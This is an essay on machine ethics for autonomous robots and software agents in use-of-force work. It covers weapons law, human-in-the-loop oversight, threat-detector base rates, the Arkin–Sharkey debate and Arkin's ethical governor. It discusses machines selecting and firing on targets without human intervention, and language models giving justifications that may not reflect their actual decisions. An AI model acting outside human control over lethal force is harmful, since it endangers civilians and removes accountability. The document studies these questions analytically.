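# Machine ethics for autonomous agents in use-of-force and hazardous field operations

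## What a field agent is and what machine ethics asks of it

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines themselves behave in morally acceptable ways. Philosophers and engineers have worked on it since about 2000, often with care robots, driverless cars or medical software in mind. The problem is harder when the machine works beside soldiers, police officers, rescuers or bomb technicians, because it may carry a weapon, the people around it may have seconds to react, and its orders may be unlawful, mistaken or badly worded.

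A field agent is a robot or software agent that acts with some autonomy beside a human team in dangerous work. It needs only a little autonomy to qualify. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, the introduction to a 2019 journal issue on the subject, call the usual arrangement "supervised autonomy", in which a person watches and can step in while the machine makes the low-level decisions. A robot whose every movement is controlled by a technician's joystick falls just outside the definition. It would qualify if it picked its own footing on a staircase or drove itself back along its route when the radio failed. Many of the machines now in service are close to this boundary. They come in roughly four kinds.

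- An armed drone carries a weapon to a target. With Ukraine's newest interceptors, as Outlook India (2026) reports from the country's defence ministry, an operator selects the incoming drone and gives the command to attack, and the interceptor can then do the rest. Escort aircraft, which are uncrewed jets that take tasks from the pilot of a fighter flying nearby, are a newer relative that several air forces have been testing.
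- A police or military ground robot goes through the door first. Police operators mostly drive theirs by remote control, to look into rooms and talk to whoever is inside. Armies use ground robots to haul supplies and fetch the wounded, and have put guns on some.
- A bomb-disposal robot lets a technician inspect and handle a suspect package from a distance; a rescue robot lets a team search a collapsed building that nobody can safely enter.
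- A language-model adviser is software of the kind that powers chatbots, which summarises reports for a commander and drafts options. The commander decides.

It is often hard to tell how much the humans decide. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack. Accounts of the best-known recent example, a Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, rely on wreckage and Ukrainian assessments.

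### The machine's conduct and the people's conduct

Winfield and colleagues divide the wider field into two branches. The larger one deals with how developers, manufacturers and operators should behave so that robots and AI do less harm. The smaller one, machine ethics, deals with how the machine itself should behave. For example, the larger branch covers whether a police department should buy an armed robot and how it should train the officers who work with it, while machine ethics covers whether the robot should fire when carrying out an order. The term "robot ethics" can be confusing because Winfield and colleagues use it for the ethics of the people, while the philosopher James Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, used it for the ethics of the machine.

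A common objection to machine ethics is that its robots are just safe robots with extras ("safety plus"), and that calling them ethical is an exaggeration. Winfield and colleagues reply with the example of a child who is looking at her phone and about to walk into a hole in the pavement. Someone who stops her keeps her safe and also does something good, because of the intention behind the act. They grant that robots have no intentions, but argue that designers do and that an ethical robot puts those intentions into effect. This reply concedes part of the objection, because if the goodness lies in the designers' intentions, the robot is a means by which people act well at a distance and adds no moral judgement of its own. That is probably the right way to see a field agent, since it keeps attention on the people who chose what the machine would do.

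### Moor's four classes

Moor sorted machines by how ethics enters into them. Of the field examples below, only the relief robot is his, and the others were added as illustrations.

| Class | What puts an agent in it | Field example | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended that | A bomb-disposal robot that spares a technician the walk to the device | Yes, everywhere |
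| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in safeguards for fixed situations | A munition that arms only after it has flown clear of its launch crew | Yes, commonly |
| Explicit ethical agent | It applies general principles to varied situations and resolves conflicts between them | A relief robot that works out whom to help first after a disaster | In laboratories, in minimal form |
| Full ethical agent | It makes and can often justify moral judgements of many kinds, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will | The human leader of a search team | Only as human beings |

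One machine can belong to several classes, and Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. Most of the argument is about explicit agents. In 2019 Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings, and judged them "certainly implicit and, arguably, explicit". In the one nearest to field work, by Bringsjord and colleagues, a robot guards a prisoner of war who attacks it, and it must either retaliate, which would satisfy a goal of self-defence, or hold back. A logic in its software specifies which actions are forbidden, permitted or obligatory in which circumstances. Engineers can verify that logic formally, but the demonstration covers only a very limited setting.

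The count of five predates today's language models, which produce arguments about permission and obligation for almost any situation a user describes. Moor proposed judging machines empirically, either by comparing their decisions with human judgements of what a robot should do or by assessing the justifications they give, which he expected to be the more convincing evidence. By these tests, language models are stronger candidates for the explicit class than anything on the 2019 list. But the comparison of decisions has held up better as a test, because fluent justifications are now easy to produce and need not reflect whatever produced the decision.

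Moor also distinguished a robot's competence to make a decision from its permission to make it. A robot might choose a woman's next meal very well, but she would still have the right to choose it herself. Likewise, proof that a robot judges threats better than a police officer would not settle whether anyone should let it use force on its own judgement, where the stakes are higher. He thought the most serious objection to machine ethics was that computers lack common sense, because they work best in well-defined domains and poorly in open ones, such as a building after a shooting. Winfield and colleagues describe the same problem in engineering terms. Before a robot can apply any rule about harm, it has to perceive that somebody is at risk and what the risk is, which is difficult even in a laboratory.

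### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually use three labels for human involvement. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

The labels are useful but tell us less than people assume. Outlook India notes that they are not universally agreed legal classifications, and that the real degree of control depends on the design, the deployment and whether an operator can intervene before the attack. A supervisor who has half a second to veto a shot is nominally on the loop but effectively out of it. The Ukrainian interceptor has a human in the loop until the command to attack, but it is unclear which label fits the flight after that. A radio failure can also change which label applies to a machine mid-mission, with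 no change to its software.

Governments disagree about how much involvement they have promised, too. At United Nations talks in September 2026, Türkiye put on record that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. (The source is an automatic transcript from the United Nations, which is not an official record.)

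### Navigating, identifying, recommending, firing

Describing autonomy function by function is more informative. A field agent may navigate, identify what its sensors pick up, recommend an action, and fire, and it can be autonomous in any one of these while a person does the others. Outlook India gives the example of a jam-resistant drone that may find its own way to an area by camera when satellite navigation fails, but still need an operator to select and approve the target. Conversely, a weapon can have narrow autonomy in targeting without sophisticated AI.

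The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The weapon compares what its sensors detect, such as heat, shape or speed, with a stored target profile. The person who activated it may therefore not know what it will hit, or when and where.

States have been slower to agree on wording. They discuss it in a group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2025 the group's chair proposed to cover weapons that can "select and engage" a target, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a controversy over the additional word "identify". By December, the GGE's draft, *Rolling text* (2025), included the word. A weapon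 must perform every listed function to meet the definition, so each added verb can reduce the range of weapons covered.

The group settled its text in early September 2026. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the central paragraph, which covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The text is not binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that states had diluted it in the final hours, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The text may change, since the treaty's members agreed in November to spend two more years developing an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding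 treaty* (2026).

Two features of the wording affect field agents directly. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that the paragraph applies based on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. The chair also said that the people planning an attack determine the targets if they pick out a particular formation themselves, but that a system still fits the description if they give it a category and it finds the members by itself.

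The phrase "operating together" is looser than the wording of earlier drafts, which required the parts to be functionally integrated. That requirement would exclude, in Sari's example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Sari argues that under the looser phrase, equipment that is not a weapon may count as a component simply because it may feed a targeting process that includes a weapon. He finds it unclear whether the states meant this. If they did, a language-model adviser that only makes recommendations could be part of a weapon system.

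### The man in the doorway

One case will test all of these ideas. A legged robot with a camera, a loudspeaker and a weapon accompanies a team of four searching a building after a shooting. A man steps out of a doorway 12 metres away with a dark object in his hand. The robot's software labels him a threat. The team leader shouts "stop him". The link to the command post is down. Nobody yet knows what the object is. The case leaves open whether the four are police officers or soldiers, because the law on force differs between the two.

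The robot is a field agent on any reading, because it walks by itself and has classified a man without help. Its label also works as a recommendation, whether or not its makers intended one. The robot is not an autonomous weapon if its weapon can fire only when a team member operates it. If the software can pick out and shoot a person unaided, the robot fits the description on the chair's account of the September text, even if this team would never use it that way. That applies at least in war, since the treaty was not written for police work. The loop labels help little, because "human in the loop" does not specify which human. The leader is within earshot and certainly involved, while the officers at the command post have dropped out. In Moor's classes, the robot is an ethical impact agent, and also an implicit ethical agent if it has any safeguards. The scene in the corridor does not show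 whether it is an explicit one.

The harder questions are whether anyone may use force against this man and whether a machine could tell. "Stop him" might mean warning him over the loudspeaker, blocking the corridor or shooting him. If it means shooting him, it is also unclear whether the robot must obey. The team has only a moment to decide whether to believe the threat label. If the man is killed and the object turns out to be a phone, somebody must be held accountable for his death.

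The builders of such a robot have to choose beforehand which norms it will follow, including the law and the rules of engagement, which are the orders stating when, where and how a force may use violence on a given mission. They also have to choose the form those norms take in the machine, such as written constraints that software checks before each action, or dispositions that come from training on examples. Finally, they have to choose whose override it will accept, whether the leader's, the command post's, or nobody's while the link is down. These choices soon affect one another. "Never fire without a human command" is convenient to write as a constraint, but it is incomplete until someone decides whether two shouted words count as a command to fire.

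## When force is permitted, and whether a machine can tell

The law is a natural starting point for the norms built into a field agent, but two separate bodies of law govern the use of force, one for armed conflict and the other for policing. They differ most over whom an armed team may shoot. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack someone for being an enemy fighter, even if he is asleep, while police officers may shoot someone only for what that person is doing or is about to do.

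### The law of armed conflict

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Three of its duties apply to attacks in general.

- **Distinction** is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only for as long as they take part. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.
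- **Proportionality** is the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive against the anticipated military advantage. It protects bystanders. Harm to a lawful target does not count.
- **Precautions** are the steps that people planning or deciding on an attack must take to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be the wrong one. They must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it.

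The treaty also protects enemies who are out of the fight because they are in the attacker's power, are defenceless through wounds or sickness, or have clearly expressed an intention to surrender. They lose this protection if they do anything hostile or try to escape. The protection applies when the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, that a person is out of the fight, so an honest failure to notice is not always an excuse. DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of security forces, notes that the statute of the International Criminal Court makes killing a fighter who has surrendered a war crime.

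### The policing standard

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) is the closest thing to a worldwide standard for police. It guides governments, but national law decides individual cases. Officers should try non-violent means first and use force only if those means fail or hold no promise of working (necessity). The force should be proportionate to the seriousness of the offence and to the officers' legitimate aim. Before using a firearm, officers should identify themselves and give a clear warning, with enough time for the person to respond, unless that would endanger someone or be pointless. They may shoot to kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Amnesty International's *Use of Force*, a set of guidelines on applying the principles, calls this limit the "protect-life" principle.

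"Proportionality" means different things in war and in policing. A soldier weighs harm to bystanders against military advantage, while a police officer weighs harm to the suspect against the threat. An engineer who programmed a police robot with the soldier's version would leave out harm to the suspect, the person the police version mainly protects.

### The two standards in the corridor

If the team searching the building are soldiers in an armed conflict and know that the man in the doorway belongs to the enemy's forces, they may shoot him without warning, whether he is holding a pistol or a phone, unless he is surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. If they are police officers, they may shoot to kill only if nothing else will protect a life, even if they know he is the gunman they came for. A man holding a phone does not usually threaten anyone's life. Here, nobody knows who he is or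 what he is holding, so under both standards the team should hold fire, take cover and challenge him over the loudspeaker. The standards can differ once the team knows more. An enemy uniform would allow soldiers to shoot but would give police little reason to. Both could shoot if he raised a gun towards the team. If a woman is standing behind him, soldiers may accept some risk to her as long as it is not excessive, whereas the police principles contain no such trade-off.

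The United Nations principles also cover soldiers who exercise police powers, so the team's uniforms do not determine which standard applies. A search after a shooting is usually police work, whoever does it. The robot's camera footage from the corridor would not show whether the country is in an armed conflict or whether this search is part of it. Somebody has to decide that before the mission and set the robot accordingly.

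### What a sensor can measure

A camera or radar can measure an object's size, distance, speed and temperature. Software can turn these measurements into labels such as "person", "rifle" or "running". But the legal tests depend on whether a person means to attack, whether they are surrendering, and whether the harm to other people would be excessive.

Sometimes the measurement is a good stand-in for the legal fact. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow grants that existing systems could already tell a tank from a civilian car, and that in submarine warfare there may be nothing else around to hit. He even suggests that a system could crudely identify enemy soldiers by looking for every body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. That might work on an open battlefield, but in the building it would also pick out a security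 guard, an off-duty officer and a resident who has grabbed a hunting rifle because she heard shots.

Surrender is a harder case because nobody can write a complete list of its signs for a machine to match. The ICRC lists the usual ones (raised hands, a discarded weapon, a white flag) and then adds "any other suitable fashion". Sparrow argues that recognising surrender means recognising that a person intends to stop fighting, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that missing it would be unreasonable. Some people also fake surrender. Doing so in order to attack is itself a war crime, and soldiers may sometimes fire on people whose surrender they reasonably judge to be false. A robot that ignored raised hands would kill people who were surrendering, but one that accepted every raised hand would be easy to defeat, because its enemies could put their hands up until it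 had moved on.

Sparrow wrote in 2015 that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognize objects in real time, across varied settings and from a moving machine. That part of his argument is now much weaker. Software that tracks a person's limbs is common, and detecting raised hands in good light is no longer a research problem. Judging what the person intends is harder. Current models that accept images can give a plausible account of what someone in a picture is doing, but that account may still be wrong when the picture shows a frightened man in a dark corridor.

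A robot could ask a person before it fires, but Sparrow points out that it would have to ask before every attack. Asking only when it detects a possible surrender would fail, because the dangerous cases are the surrenders it does not detect. But a robot that must always ask cannot attack when its communications link is down. Sparrow considers this a serious drawback, since working without a link is one of the main military reasons for wanting such weapons, though it hardly matters for a police robot.

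Excessive harm is the criterion furthest from anything a sensor can measure. A robot might count the people in a room, but it would also need a value for the military advantage of the attack, which depends on the commander's plan. There is no agreed formula for weighing harm to those people against that advantage, so people make a judgement and may later have to defend it.

### One flag in five

Even when a sensor measures the right thing, most of an accurate detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a patrol robot meets 1,000 people, of whom 5 are attackers. Its detector catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 2% of everybody else. It will flag about 5 attackers (0.99 × 5 = 4.95) and about 20 harmless people (0.02 × 995 = 19.9), so only about one in five of the people it flags is an attacker. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect because the share of alarms that are correct depends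 on how common attackers are (the base rate) as well as on the quality of the detector.

The table applies the same detector in three places. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Setting | People | Attackers | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street patrol | 1,000 | 5 | 4.95 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Building after a shooting | 40 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 56% |
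| Position under assault | 1,000 | 200 | 198 | 16 | 93% |

In the building, a flag on the man in the doorway would be right a little more than half the time if the gunman is still inside. If the gunman has already left, every flag is false. The treaty sets no percentage at which doubt ends, but a 44% chance that the man is harmless is doubt by any ordinary standard. The team leader would also need to know which row of the table applied to her situation. A screen label reading "threat: 99%" would mislead her badly if the figure came from a test in which half the people were attackers.

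Better engineering helps, but for nine in ten flags on the street patrol to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.055%, or one harmless person in 1,800. Adding a second detector could also help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 92% of the people both flagged would be attackers. But the mistakes are usually related. A black phone that looks like a pistol in one video frame looks like one in the next, and it may well fool a second camera too.

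On the street patrol, the detector leaves about 975 people unflagged, with an expected 0.05 attackers among them. The absence of a flag can therefore be a very good reason not to shoot, even though a flag is a poor reason to shoot. This favours using such a machine to hold people back from firing before considering whether it should be allowed to fire itself.

### Self-defence for a machine that can be replaced

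The law tolerates mistaken shootings in large part because a soldier or officer who waits to be sure may die. That reason does not apply to a robot. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), lists this difference first among his reasons for thinking that robots could behave better than soldiers. A robot that is unsure of a target does not need to shoot first to protect itself, and a commander can sacrifice it if necessary.

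The principles allow police officers to use firearms in self-defence against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A robot can suffer neither, so this justification does not cover a robot protecting itself. A man who attacks it with a crowbar is damaging property, and no officer could lawfully shoot him just for that. The principles also urge governments to equip police with shields and bullet-proof transport, so that they have less need for weapons of any kind. An expendable robot is more like this protective equipment than like an officer.

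The answer is less clear in war. An enemy soldier who fires on a robot is a lawful target anyway, and a civilian who does so is probably taking a direct part in hostilities, at least while firing. The law of armed conflict therefore often permits a shot that also saves the machine. Commanders and designers have to decide whether the robot should take that shot, and they have good reasons to set a stricter rule. A civilian who attacks the robot may be a looter or a teenager with a stone, and if the robot holds fire when it should have shot, the army loses a machine.

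A robot, then, should probably accept risks that a soldier or officer need not, with two qualifications. First, damage to the robot can put people in danger, for instance if an attacker is about to take its weapon. Force may then be lawful, but the justification is the danger to those people. Second, the robot's ability to wait protects the suspect only if the robot is alone with him. In the corridor, four people are standing next to it, and if the dark object is a gun, they could be shot while the robot waits for a better look. The robot is most useful here if it goes ahead while the team stay behind cover. Having that option also makes it harder for the team to claim that shooting the man was unavoidable.

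### Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016, police in Dallas used a robot to kill a gunman, apparently the first such killing by police in the United States. The man had shot dead five officers at a protest and then held out inside a college building. After hours of negotiation failed, police sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying about a pound of explosive, which they detonated beside him. The police chief said that other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger.

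The case bears on whether force was necessary, but not on whether a machine can judge a threat, because people drove the robot and set off the charge. The gunman had shown that he would kill, and any officer who approached him would have risked being killed. But the robot meant that no officer had to approach, and a critic can ask why the police could not have kept waiting. The answer depends on how well they had contained him and whether they believed his claims to have planted bombs.

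In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and that risk outweighed any other option available to them. The police said they had no plans to fit robots with guns but might send one in with explosives. After protests, the board reversed itself a week later, barred lethal use for the time being and sent the matter back to a committee. The threshold it had first approved was close to the ordinary one for officers with guns. People objected mostly to the use of a robot, and some feared that killing at a distance would become too easy. They were objecting to robots under remote control, before anyone had proposed letting a robot decide whether to use force.

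### Arkin's argument that machines could do better

The discussion so far has compared machines with what the law requires, and they have done badly. But people break the law too. Arkin's argument, the best-known case for giving armed robots more autonomy, compares machines with real soldiers. It has four steps.

1. Soldiers under fear, anger and strain break the rules of war.
2. Machines need not have any of those causes in them.
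3. Engineers can make machines that comply with the rules.
4. Machines could therefore comply better than soldiers do, and fewer civilians would suffer.

Arkin bases his claim about soldiers mainly on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% of them reported mistreating noncombatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines thought noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% of all respondents thought every noncombatant should be treated as an insurgent. If a comrade injured or killed an innocent person, 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report him. Respondents with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

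These disturbing figures support a link between anger and abuse, but they support the comparison with machines less well. The survey recorded attitudes and admitted misconduct in one war, and most of that misconduct was far less serious than killing. Arkin does not list the rate at which soldiers unlawfully shoot people, which is the number a machine would have to beat. He also notes that, despite their training, 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, and removing anger would not fix that lack of knowledge.

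Few critics dispute that a robot feels no fear or rage, but emotion is only part of Arkin's own list of explanations for war crimes. The list also includes unclear orders, an enemy who is hard to identify, and pressure from above for a high body count, all of which can affect a robot through the people who program and command it. Some human feelings also protect civilians. Arkin cites a wartime study of 400 American soldiers in which only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had been able to. Historians have doubted those figures, but if many people are reluctant to kill, replacing soldiers with robots would remove that restraint along with the anger.

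Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, disputes the claim that engineers can make machines comply. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), he argued that robots could neither tell combatants from noncombatants nor ensure a proportionate response. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he called for a ban on autonomous lethal targeting by free-ranging robots and attributed much of the support for such robots to misunderstandings about the limits of AI. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) still describes the failure to reliably tell combatants from noncombatants as the critics' core objection. It also reports their worry that some weapons are too unpredictable for commanders to take proper precautions.

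In reply, Arkin concedes that finding better ways to tell combatants from noncombatants is among the "daunting problems" that remain. In a chapter for the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2017), he adds that ethical and legal rules are abstract, open to interpretation and often in conflict, and he puts battlefield use of this kind of technology at "likely a decade or two away". (His own attempt to build it, the ethical governor, belongs with the other systems of written rules.) He argues that robots might one day reduce civilian casualties because they could eventually have wider sensors and process information faster than people, and he has opposed an outright ban as premature.

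Both men have been partly right. Around 2012, sceptics expected machines to manage only limited visual discrimination, in narrow settings, for decades to come. Machines have since moved well past that in recognising vehicles and visible weapons. Progress has been much slower in identifying fighters without uniforms, who may look no different from civilians. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars critical of these weapons, records a middle position among the opposing arguments, that even a limited ability to discriminate might reduce harm. The base-rate arithmetic supports this position for a machine that stops bad shots, but much less for one that initiates fire.

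Peter Asaro, a philosopher and a founder of ICRAC, argued in a 2012 article on banning autonomous weapons that people have a duty not to let machines decide whether to kill, however well the machines' choices might match the rules. His reason is that a killing in war is lawful only if it meets the requirements of distinction and proportionality, and that deciding whether it does takes human judgement. Arkin's answer is that a human remains in charge at the highest level. In his chapter for UNODA, he compares the robot to a soldier, who also carries out a commander's mission and must obey the law while doing so. This meets only part of the objection, because Asaro wants a human judgement about each killing, and a commander who orders a search has not judged whether any particular person found there may be killed. We accept this with soldiers because they can make that judgement themselves,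 but whether a machine can do so is the point in dispute.

Sparrow sets out three possible standards for how well a machine must recognise surrender, and they would work equally well for recognising threats. The lowest is the actual performance of soldiers in the field. The next is the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, as the rules already require. The highest is near-perfection, on the ground that a person who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked. Suppose soldiers in the field wrongly shoot 10 of every 100 people who surrender, careful soldiers would shoot 3, and a robot would shoot 8. Sending the robot instead of soldiers would save two lives, but it would still do worse than we are entitled to demand of a human. Arkin would send it. In a later article, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow objects that this choice relies on a controversial moral view in which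 outcomes are essentially all that matters. The objection is fair, but so is the reply that outcomes matter a great deal to the two people who would live.

### The dignity argument

Some opponents would reject the robot even if it never made a mistake, because they believe nobody should be killed by a process that cannot grasp what killing is. They argue that a soldier can recognise that he is ending a human life and could decide not to, whereas a machine matches a pattern and fires, treating the victim as an object to be sorted. Sparrow similarly argues that using such a weapon fails to express respect for the enemy as a person, or even expresses contempt. The idea is still politically influential. In a joint statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) published before the November treaty talks, the director of Stop Killer Robots warned that autonomous weapons could reshape warfare in ways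 that undermine human dignity.

The usual reply is that many lawful weapons fail the same test. An artillery shell cannot understand what killing is, and the crew that fires it may never see the people it hits. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's paper of the same main title, argues that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory, so it cannot support a moral distinction. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a person chose where to send the shell, whereas an autonomous weapon may select the victim. That answer works for a shell aimed at a particular bunker, but less well for a barrage across a wide area or a missile that homes in on whichever radar is switched on.

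Anti-personnel mines are a difficult example for both sides. They kill whoever steps on them, with no human judgement at that moment, and armies used them lawfully for generations. Most states have since banned them, but largely because they maim civilians long after the fighting has ended, rather than because no human decides whom they kill.

The dignity argument seems strongest in policing. A soldier may often attack without warning, so the two sides may have no exchange for a machine to disrupt. A police officer normally has to challenge the suspect, give him time to respond and take account of what he does. If a suspect in a doorway calls out that he lives there, he is owed a hearing from someone who can understand what a mistake would mean. That is a good reason to leave the decision to kill him to a person, though that position would be hard to maintain if robots shot far fewer innocent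 people than officers do.

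## Norms written as explicit rules

One way to give a field agent norms is to write them as conditions that its software checks before it acts. The best-known attempt to do this for lethal force is the ethical governor, a software component that checks each proposed use of force against explicit constraints. Ronald Arkin and his students at Georgia Tech designed it in the late 2000s. Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. The US Army Research Office supported the project with a three-year grant of $300,000, far less than Arkin's earlier defence grants. He told Communications of the ACM that he did not know whether the military would ever use the result.

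### From perceptions to permitted shots

Arkin describes a robot's behaviour as a function, β(s) → r, that turns a stimulus s into a response r. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs, 2010), a set of lecture slides on Arkin's work, gives the example of a behaviour that responds to an obstacle with "stop" and to a clear path with "drive ahead". A stimulus consists of the class that the perception software assigns to an object, such as "combatant", and a measure of certainty, λ. Mission planners set a threshold, τ, for each class beforehand. If λ is below τ, the response is null, and the robot does nothing about that object.

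Several behaviours usually run at once, so another function weighs their outputs and combines them into one overt response, ρ, which is what the robot actually does. Arkin then sorts the possible overt responses into nested sets:

P(ethical lethal) ⊂ P(lethal) ⊂ P(all)

Driving down a corridor is nonlethal, so it belongs only to the largest set. Firing at a soldier belongs to the lethal set, and the constraints determine whether it also belongs to the smallest set, which contains the permissible lethal responses. The constraints are prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations, which come only from the rules of engagement. A lethal response is permissible only if no active prohibition applies to it and at least one active obligation calls for it. The governor replaces any other lethal response with the null response or an acceptable alternative.

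The second condition makes the governor stricter than the law, because the robot does not shoot unless someone has written an obligation that covers the situation. The law usually permits soldiers to attack a lawful target but does not require them to.

Arkin also sketched a way to build each behaviour so that it never proposes an unethical response. Briggs compares this to not shovelling too much coal into a steam engine. Arkin described this idea as only initial thoughts, and his team instead developed the governor into a working prototype.

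### One constraint as the system stores it

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, show how the governor stores the rule that protects cultural sites. Slightly shortened, the record looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Activity | Active |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
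| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The software evaluates only the last line. If both statements in it are true, the prohibition applies and the robot may not attack. The descriptions are for the operator, who can read why the robot did not attack.

The formula does not quite match the description, because it protects any identified target near a building rather than the building itself. The law also sometimes lets an army attack a historic building when the enemy is fighting from it, and the formula has no exception for that. A commander may well prefer the more cautious version, but it is a policy choice that a reader could easily mistake for a translation of the law.

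Constraints from the laws of war stay in the robot's long-term memory from one mission to the next, and changing them requires two-key permission. Constraints from the rules of engagement are stored in short-term memory because they differ between missions.

### The governor's cycle

The governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. It considers an attack only if people have authorised lethal force, there is a military need for it, and someone has accepted responsibility. It then evaluates the attack in four steps.

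1. It gathers evidence. One module turns sensor data, target information and mission settings into statements such as "target is within the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks). The module works these out afresh in every cycle.
2. It checks the constraints, starting with the prohibitions. If one of them applies, the governor blocks the attack. If none does, it looks for an obligation, and it blocks the attack if it finds none.
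3. It chooses a weapon and a position to release it from. Beginning with the most effective weapon, it searches the positions from which that weapon would neutralise the target, discards any that would violate a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm to others. If even that harm is too great, it tries a less effective weapon.
4. It permits or suppresses the attack. After a suppression, the robot continues its mission, and the governor reports which constraint blocked the attack so that a commander or the planning software can look for another option.

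The robot may not attack a target it has not identified with enough certainty, but it may manoeuvre for a better look. If the system has recorded that an enemy is wounded or has surrendered, it reclassifies him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner.

Whether harm is "too great" in step 3 depends on a table that relates harm to military necessity, which the system rates from 1 to 5. The governor accepts no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. The designers made up these values for the prototype. The table avoids having to measure excessive harm by taking military necessity, the hardest input, as a number. Whoever sets necessity at 5 has made most of the proportionality judgement in advance, perhaps before anyone has seen the target.

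### Two simulated attacks

Arkin's team tested the prototype in the MissionLab simulator. A simulated uncrewed aircraft flew a set route over two kill zones, with authority to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks. The team programmed the aircraft's controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to restrain.

In one scenario, loosely modelled on a real event, the aircraft found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the controller proposed an attack. The evidence module recorded that the aircraft had identified the target, that it was inside a kill zone and that it was close to a cultural landmark. The prohibition in the table above therefore applied, and the governor suppressed the attack.

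In another scenario, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition ruled out the attack itself, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys called for it. According to the weapon statistics, a 500-pound bomb was 90% effective against a small convoy, compared with 20% for a missile and 2% for a gun. The governor rejected release positions from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building, and found one that spared both. It permitted the attack even though people in the taxi might still have died, because the necessity rating allowed limited collateral damage.

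In both scenarios the software applied its rules correctly to the facts it received. But the designers supplied many of those facts, including the protected sites, the kill zones, the necessity rating and the weapon statistics. The soldiers in the simulation also really were soldiers. Arkin and his co-authors acknowledged that the project assumes accurate target identification, which they considered beyond the state of the art in most situations. In 2019, Winfield and colleagues noted that Arkin's original governor had not run on real robots.

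Shim, Arkin and Pettinatti later gave a related ethical governor to a robot that watches a patient talking to a healthcare adviser. According to Winfield and colleagues, the robot senses how loudly the patient is speaking, when he stands up to leave and when the adviser asks him to take a medicine, and it intervenes with speech and gestures. This governor's task is much easier than the military one's, because a microphone can nearly measure whether a patient is yelling, and no instrument comes as close to measuring whether a man is a combatant.

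### A running total called guilt

The governor works before the robot fires, and a second component, the ethical adaptor, responds to the results. After each attack, the robot estimates the harm from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground, then compares the estimate with the governor's prediction. If the harm exceeded the prediction by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds to a running total that the designers call guilt. Criticism from an operator can also raise the total. The designers stress that the robot feels nothing and that the word refers only to a variable.

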